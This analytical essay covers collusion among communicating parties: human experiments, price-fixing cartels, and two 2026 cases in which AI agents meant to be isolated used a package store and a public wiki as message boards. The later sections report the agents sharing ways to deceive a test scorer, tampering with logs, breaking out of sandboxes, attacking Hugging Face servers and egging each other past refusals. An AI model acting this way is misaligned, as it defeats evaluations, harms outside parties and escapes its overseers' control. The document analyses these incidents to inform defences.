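People who fix prices choose their own contacts, whereas a pipeline's components must use the links their designer gives them. Laboratory experiments also assign the links, so they are closer to the pipeline. Records of real conspiracies show the networks people build when they need to coordinate in secret.

### Four players who must agree

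In *Communication, Coordination and Networks*, Choi and Lee (2009) studied groups of four students who all gained from agreeing but each preferred a different agreement. The players, called N, E, S and W, each chose action n, e, s or w. If all four chose the same action, the player with that letter earned 3 tokens and the others earned 1 each. Otherwise, nobody earned anything.

Before choosing, the players exchanged messages for two or five rounds. In each round, all four named an action at the same time, and only a player's neighbours saw that player's message. The messages were not binding. In the star, E was linked to the other three. The kite added a link between N and S. The line linked N to E, E to W, and W to S. All links ran both ways.

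| Network | Links | Groups that agreed after two rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6 | 65% | 70% |
| Kite | 4 | 56% | 68% |
| Star | 3 | 64% | 73% |
| Line | 3 | 28% | 50% |

Without messages, only 5% of groups agreed. These percentages come from the working paper. The 2014 journal version also reports large differences between networks and better coordination after longer conversations.

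The star and the line each have half as many links as the complete network, but the star did about as well as the complete network and the line did much worse. Distance probably explains this. In the star, N's first message can influence E's second, which S and W both see before they act. In the line, N's first message needs three rounds to reach S, so with two rounds the ends can't influence each other. The line also gained the most from longer talk.

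Each condition had a single session of 16 or 20 students. They played 20 games, or 30 in the session without messages, and a computer formed new groups at random for each game. The statistical tests treat every game as independent although the same people kept playing, so they overstate how certain the results are. The line's disadvantage after two rounds is still large, but the small differences among the other networks may be due to chance.

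A central position also gave a player more influence over which action the group chose. When groups in the star agreed after two rounds, they settled on E's preferred action 76% of the time, compared with 56% in the kite. The link between N and S seems to have helped them resist E. In the few cases where N and S had just named the same action and E had named a different one, each switched to E's action in the final choice less than 30% of the time. A star player who disagreed with E switched at least 65% of the time. A link between C1 and C2 could similarly help two honest critics resist a component that influences both, although it would also help them collude.

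None of these networks had one-way links, but Choi and Lee describe earlier two-player experiments that did. In a 1989 experiment by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, players with conflicting preferences agreed much more often when only one could send a message than when both sent messages at once. With one sender, they usually settled on the outcome the sender preferred. In the stag hunt, where a player who joins in alone does badly, two-way messages worked better than one-way messages.

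Banning backflow should therefore do little to stop components that only need to settle on one of several schemes. It should do more when collusion is risky, for example when a critic would be penalized if another critic flagged the scheme.

### Sellers with and without talk

In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) tested how talk affects prices in markets of two, four, six and eight sellers. In each period, every seller chose a price from 0 to 100. The seller with the lowest price served all 300 simulated customers, and sellers who tied split the profit. Production cost nothing, so competition should push the price to 0 or 1.

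The same students first played 29 periods without communicating, then 24 with a minute of typed group chat before each choice. The table shows average selling prices, excluding the first five periods.

| Sellers | Without talk | With talk | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets once the sellers could talk. Practice doesn't explain the rise, since four-seller markets where sellers could never talk averaged only 2.8 in the first phase and 5.7 in the second.

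Standard theory predicts less collusion than this. As in Christiano's cookie truce, breaking the arrangement pays once and ends all later gains. If n sellers share a profit equally and one who undercuts the others takes all of it, colluding is at least as good when

1/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ (n − 1)/n,

where δ is the probability of another period. After period 20, δ was 5/6, or about 0.83. Eight sellers would need 0.875, so undercutting should have paid, but with talk they still kept the average price above 55. A designer can't assume that collusion will fail just because a calculation of this kind says it doesn't pay.

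When sellers couldn't talk, going from two sellers to four almost eliminated high prices, whereas when they could talk, prices were only about 41% lower with eight sellers than with two. This suggests that Drexler's conditions on numbers and communication reinforce each other, at least among people. Talking raised prices most with four sellers, but the evidence that this effect differs from the effect with two is borderline (p = 0.055).

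Fonseca and Normann also reversed the order in six four-seller markets, letting sellers talk first and then closing the chat. Prices averaged 89.0 with talk and 67.0 after the chat closed. The second figure is about 11 times the average in four-seller markets where sellers had not yet talked. The markets varied widely and this difference is also borderline (p = 0.055), but it suggests that removing a channel may not end an arrangement the channel helped to create.

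The chat reached every seller, so the experiment compares broadcast with no messages and can't show what a sparser network would have done. Message content also matters. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that exchanging verifiable facts about past conduct (hard information) raised prices only slightly, while exchanging unverifiable statements about future conduct (soft information) raised them substantially. This gives some support to restricting critics to checkable findings about a plan, although a critic could still hide a signal in its choice of findings.

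### The electrical-equipment conspiracies

In the 1950s, managers at General Electric, Westinghouse and other American manufacturers met secretly to fix the prices of heavy electrical equipment. A judge jailed seven executives in February 1961, gave 23 others suspended sentences and fined the companies nearly $2 million, according to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*. Geis writes in *White Collar Crime* that the defendants included several vice-presidents of the two largest companies.

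The sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner reconstructed three of these conspiracies in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (1993). They used archival records, including testimony to a Senate inquiry, to work out who had communicated with whom about the prices of switchgear, transformers and turbines.

openscienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”* summarises what they found. Turbine deals were complex and ambiguous, and that conspiracy was the most centralised. Orders for switchgear and transformers were more routine, and the conspirators organised themselves in two looser tiers, with a buffer between senior executives and the managers below them. Theories of efficient organisation predict the opposite, with central control for routine work and decentralisation for complex work. Baker and Faulkner concluded that these secret networks did not follow the same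 logic of efficiency as lawful business.

Four things raised a participant's chance of a guilty verdict, listed here from the strongest to the weakest:

- being in the thick of the conspiracy
- taking part in a decentralised conspiracy
- being a top executive in the centralised turbine conspiracy
- being a middle manager

Every contact is a potential witness, which probably explains the first result. The lack of a buffer may explain why top executives were at particular risk in the turbine conspiracy. Overall, though, participants were more likely to be found guilty in the decentralised conspiracies.

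A network can also be centralised without being dense. A star, for example, is as centralised as a network can be but has few links. The turbine conspiracy could therefore have coordinated well with few contacts, as Choi and Lee's star did.

Three networks from one industry can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of the product and the people involved. The measure of contacts is also a problem, because someone whom many witnesses named would look well connected in the records and would also be easier to convict.

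### Do conspirators choose sparse networks?

A simple calculation shows why they might. Suppose each link has a 10% chance of exposing the group, independently of the others, and that the group succeeds only if it both agrees and escapes exposure. Using Choi and Lee's results after two rounds, the chances of success are:

| Network | Agrees | Escapes exposure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 65% | 53% (0.9⁶) | 35% |
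| Kite | 56% | 66% (0.9⁴) | 37% |
| Star | 64% | 73% (0.9³) | 47% |
| Line | 28% | 73% (0.9³) | 20% |

Under these assumptions, conspirators would choose the star. Cutting links helps them hide, but a badly arranged sparse network, such as the line, can lose more in coordination than it gains in secrecy. The calculation leaves out one weakness of the star, which is that an investigator who persuades E to talk learns every name. In the line, nobody has direct contact with more than two others.

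The evidence that real conspirators make this choice is weak. Ponce and Roldán (2017), in *How a cartel operates*, used European Commission data to reconstruct communication in a graphite electrode cartel. The network was decentralised and had only a small share of the possible links, and they suggest that its designers may have limited contact for security. But large networks tend to look sparse whether or not their members have anything to hide. If 40 people each have four contacts, they use only about 10% of the possible links.

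There is better evidence that people say less when talking is risky. In the experiment *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, firms facing sanctions were significantly less likely to discuss price-fixing explicitly, and average prices were lower when the talk was less explicit. The firms traded some coordination for secrecy by changing what they said, so the experiment doesn't show that they would cut communication links.

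More records of cartels wouldn't settle the matter, because the available cases are a biased sample. Fonseca and Normann point out that researchers see only industries that formed a cartel, were caught and faced prosecution. Suppose 50 cartels have sparse networks and 50 have dense ones, and investigators catch 10% of the sparse cartels and 30% of the dense. They would find five sparse cartels and 15 dense ones, so sparse networks would appear to make up 25% of cartels instead of 50%.

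Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, use a further experiment to argue that sellers who can collude without talking also have little reason to risk a cartel. Research on other secret groups doesn't fill the gap, since much of it relied on simulations, theoretical models and speculation, as Crossley and colleagues (2012) found in a study of the British suffragettes.

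A sparse pipeline doesn't necessarily hide collusion, even if conspirators do prefer sparse networks. Having few links helps a cartel because investigators don't know who is in contact, and each extra contact creates another witness or record. A pipeline's designer already knows the nine declared links and can record everything that crosses them, which is easier than recording 42 links. However, fewer honest components see each message in a sparse pipeline, so there are fewer witnesses.

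### Applying human anti-collusion measures to AI agents

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines which measures against human collusion could work on AI agents. It covers sanctions, rewards for confessing or reporting, monitoring, market design, and governance. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test its proposals.

Market design comes closest to restricting a communication graph. In an open auction, bidders can signal to each other and punish a rival immediately, so competition specialists often recommend sealed bids. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding plans for future price rises, which removed a broadcast channel. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues propose that agents act without seeing what the others are doing, exchange only information relevant to the task, and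 receive delayed or combined feedback. They also suggest giving agents different information, hiding their identities and using different models.

Their proposals can conflict. Leniency programmes give immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess, so each member must worry that another will confess first. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel of European truck makers to which it belonged. Idowu and colleagues note that restricting communication could make it harder for agents to report collusion. In the pipeline, C1 can send messages only to J, so it has nowhere to report a scheme that includes J. A one-way link from each component to a human auditor would solve this without creating a path back into the system.

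Sanctions are harder to transfer to AI agents because they depend on a lasting identity. A developer can copy an agent, change it slightly or restart it under another name, and Idowu and colleagues say there is no agreed point at which it becomes a different agent. Penalties during training avoid part of this problem. In one simulation Idowu and colleagues describe, pricing programs almost stopped colluding when the researchers heavily penalised prices above the market average.

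Fonseca and Normann's sellers remembered their arrangement after the chat closed, but a designer can restart AI components without any record of earlier tasks. Restarting them would erase any arrangement they had made while running, but not one they had learned in training. It would also erase any memory of punishment, so the components would have less reason to fear being caught again.

A designer can rerun saved copies of AI components with one message removed, which investigators can't do with a cartel. But two copies of a model are more alike than any two executives, so studies of people probably understate how well copies can coordinate without talking.

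No regulator can stop executives from telephoning each other, but a designer may be able to cut components off from all outside contact. In this respect, a closed pipeline is more like Fonseca and Normann's laboratory than a real industry. However, Idowu and colleagues warn that agents without direct messages might still coordinate through the timing or order of their actions, which a designer would also have to control.

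## Deployed AI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other

In 2026, two large groups of AI agents exchanged thousands of messages although nobody had given them a channel to do so. In each group, many agents worked in parallel on their own tasks, rather than in a pipeline with critics and a judge, and the declared graph had no links between them. Such a graph satisfies all three rules of the proposal, so both cases show what can happen when the effective graph differs from the declared one.

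### A package store that became a message board

The first group of agents was taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, inside OpenAI. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. In early July, OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the agents to be fully isolated from one another, according to the evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research.

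Agents in all the sandboxes could install software from one internal package store, a server that keeps copies of programs so that agents don't have to download them from the internet. The store doesn't separate its users' activity, so agents could see traces of each other in it before any of them tried to communicate. On July 8, an agent that had judged its task impossible left a request for help in the store, and other agents found it and replied.

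By the end of July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to pass the test. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An AI model made these classifications, and METR had no time to inspect them in detail.

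Within hours of the first message, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. They kept looking for ways to deceive the scorer because the test's published paper led them to expect a further check on how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, without the attack.

This still meets the definition of collusion. OpenAI ran the test to measure whether an agent could exploit a particular weakness, and passing with a shared flag would make that measurement worthless. The definition doesn't require a plan against the developer, and METR found little sign of one. When agents discussed tampering with the records of their own actions, they said they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

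### Assignments, vetoes and volunteers

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many of these look too terse for an outsider to follow, but other agents generally responded to them correctly at once. METR suggests the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also invented personal mailboxes twice, about five hours apart, and METR believes the second inventor had not copied the first.

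One agent became a major coordinator. It had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger computing budget, and it took over that agent's notes. It then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients delegated parts of their work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents studied the scorer, while others tried to alter the target programs or the logs. The agents adopted commands such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to manage shared resources.

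The agents often failed to coordinate. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Others overwrote work that a colleague had asked them to leave alone.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. METR saw a few exchanges of favours but noticed no free-riding. Most of this sharing, unlike Christiano's cookie truce, needed no threat of punishment, because a method of passing the test was useful to every agent and the one that found it usually lost nothing by posting it. Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain why the volunteers put their own tasks at risk.

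When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined the attack. But most agents in the test never reached the board. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, 1,200 would be 6% of them. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they could work. It also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

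A few agents refused to take part, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some that described the attack as unethical. Their refusal didn't stop the others, because Drexler's condition on defectors helps only against a scheme that needs every agent, and this one could proceed without any particular agent. The agents that refused also had no declared link to a person who could have intervened. Messages from other agents could also weaken an agent's restraint. One agent paused because the code it was about to run was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

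METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. The agreed period began on June 26, but almost everything the team read dated from July 7 to July 13. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them. METR warns that this model's summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were, and it can't rule out deliberate deception. The message counts come from the stored board and are more dependable than the account of how well the group worked together.

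### A new board two days after a wipe

The July board had a predecessor, which appeared while OpenAI was training new models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note in the store asking for a missing file |
| May 13 | Other agents begin to find such notes and add their own |
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI observes an agent using the board |
| June 27 | Responders connect unusual network activity to the board and advise that the test can continue |
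| July 5–6 | OpenAI takes the store offline and rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| July 8 | Agents in a new round of tests create new boards in the rebuilt store |
| July 11 | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI disables 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages |

OpenAI rebuilt the store because agents had gained administrator access to it and their activity had made it unavailable. The rebuild erased the board as a side effect, and the leaders responsible for the response did not yet realise how significant the board was. The first new post appeared about 19 hours after the earliest agents in METR's data began work.

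After the store was erased, its past use could still affect agents through training. OpenAI says the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed. The company reviewed the model's written reasoning from one training run and found that the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which probably made the store a more obvious place to leave messages during the July tests.

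OpenAI attributes the habit to training in which agents had an official tool for working together and benefited from collaborating. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without that tool, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The July board also outlasted the agents that built it. METR found that a later group of agents came across it after July 13 and adopted its method of signing messages, which earlier agents had introduced to prevent impersonation.

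### About 18,000 posts on a public wiki

Outside researchers reported the second case on the website collusion.wiki. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on an old German-language wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers believe the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

The agents answered timed questions, usually in sets of five. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then a long interval to prepare, but only about a minute for each later question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a posted answer could save most of the work. Advance notice of a later question helped even more.

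Agents began by posting useful links on May 24. On June 16 they started messaging each other in large numbers, and they made around 13,000 edits over the next seven days. They asked for answers, pooled results and exchanged advice about their restrictions. One agent posted a way around the network limits, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked.

The researchers attribute the agents to OpenAI on several grounds:

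- Many agents gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Of about 17,000 edits on the main wiki, 98.5% came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses heavily.
- Within minutes of an edit, requests for the same page usually arrived from addresses that OpenAI lists for its web-reading tool.
- People using addresses registered to OpenAI apparently began to visit the wiki on June 21, and the agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits in early July.

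Some of these grounds are weak, since anyone can choose a name and many companies rent computers from Azure. The requests from the web-reading tool tie the agents to OpenAI's models, but an OpenAI customer could have been running the agents. The researchers think this is unlikely because the activity was large and lasted for weeks, and because OpenAI's public safeguards would probably have blocked some of it. The visits just before the posts stopped are more direct evidence that OpenAI was running the agents, although OpenAI might also have looked at the wiki before cutting off a customer.

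The researchers call their findings preliminary. They could read what the agents posted but not the reasoning behind it, so the evidence about motive is weaker than in the first case. Some pages can't be recovered, and the researchers don't know whether the tasks belonged to training or testing. They believe these agents were distinct from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. They note that the final reports by OpenAI and METR don't explicitly mention the wiki.

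Deleting posts was also harder on the wiki. OpenAI could rebuild or switch off its own package store, but the wiki belonged to someone else. The wiki's administrator deleted pages, and one agent responded by creating a backup it expected to last longer. Reid and colleagues make the same distinction between systems in which one organisation governs every agent and open environments with no central authority.

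### One store and 1.4 million ordered pairs

The declared graph linked none of the 1,438,800 ordered pairs (1,200 × 1,199) among the 1,200 agents. Once every agent could both write to the store and read from it, those 2,400 links gave every pair a path. About 25,000 messages on the board named a recipient, but any other agent there could read them too.

Both shared resources were intended only as common sources, but each became a broadcast medium once agents could write to it. A designer would have flagged the package store by listing every resource that two or more agents could reach and checking who could write to each. The web is too large to check this way, so a designer would have to test the read-only restriction itself or give agents a stored copy of the pages they need.

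The store also let information flow backwards. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so normally it can't learn how the scorer works. Some agents arranged for details of the scoring to reach the board after they had finished, and one attempt revealed part of the command that started the scorer. In a pipeline, this would be a link from the final stage back to components still working on the first. Notes that agents left before their runs ended gave the next agents a similar advantage.

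The agents had something worth sharing because their tasks were identical or similar. On the wiki, one agent's answer was often exactly what another needed. On the package store, agents with the same task formed teams, and those with different tasks still had the same scorer. Giving each agent a different task would have made answers less useful to others, but a general method of deceiving the scorer would still have helped them all. Most of the agents were also copies of one model. Because the OpenAI case combined a shared medium, similar components and a common goal, it can't show which of these mattered most, or whether a more diverse group would have cooperated as readily.

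### Whether isolation failed or nobody enforced it

One reading of these cases is that isolation doesn't hold against capable agents. Agents combined previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet from a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. They created new boards after a rebuild that had removed shared credentials and restricted the requests they could make. Most messages went through the main board, but some agents also exchanged files through other parts of the store and through outside services, so closing the main board might only have moved the traffic to those routes.

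The other reading is that OpenAI declared the agents isolated but did not enforce the isolation. The first board did not depend on a software flaw, because agents used credentials that OpenAI had given all of them for installing packages. Posting on the July board required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI staff had seen signs of the board in May and June but did not stop it, and the system that monitors agents' reasoning was not running on these tests.

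Each of the two readings fits a different boundary. OpenAI had real barriers between the sandboxes and the internet, and the agents broke through them, but the package store left a path open between agents from the start. The July rebuild doesn't change this, because it was meant to stop agents from gaining administrator access, not from reading each other's messages. The argument that very simple measures could have stopped the agents is therefore convincing for the message board but not for everything that followed. On the wiki, the restriction on writing evidently failed, but nobody outside the developer knows how strong it was.

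Neither case shows how the same agents would have behaved with a store built to keep them apart. Such a store would be harder to secure with more agents, because once one agent finds a way to leave a message, the others only have to find the message. Suppose 10,000 agents share a resource and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way to leave a message. About ten will succeed on average, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000 (0.999^10,000). To keep the chance of even one success at 1%, the designer would have to reduce each agent's chance to about one in a million.

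METR mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

### What OpenAI changed

After disabling the message areas on July 20, OpenAI removed the package store from its research sandboxes. It says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk agents can reach, and placing two independent layers of network control around them. It also prohibits any route from these agents to the internet, direct or through another system, except a service that supplies cached pages. These changes are meant to bring the communication paths that agents can actually use closer to the declared ones.

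OpenAI is also changing how it trains the agents. It is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely, which would remove much of the reason for seeking help from other agents. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That may be harder, because OpenAI still wants its agents to cooperate when it gives them permission, so they must be able to tell whether they have it.

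Before these changes, agents in the tests ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. In a new evaluation based on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The evaluation didn't measure how often agents contacted each other, so it doesn't show that instructions would have prevented a message board.

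OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing how this incident had happened, so the estimate doesn't show how well the monitor would detect agents that coordinate in new ways.
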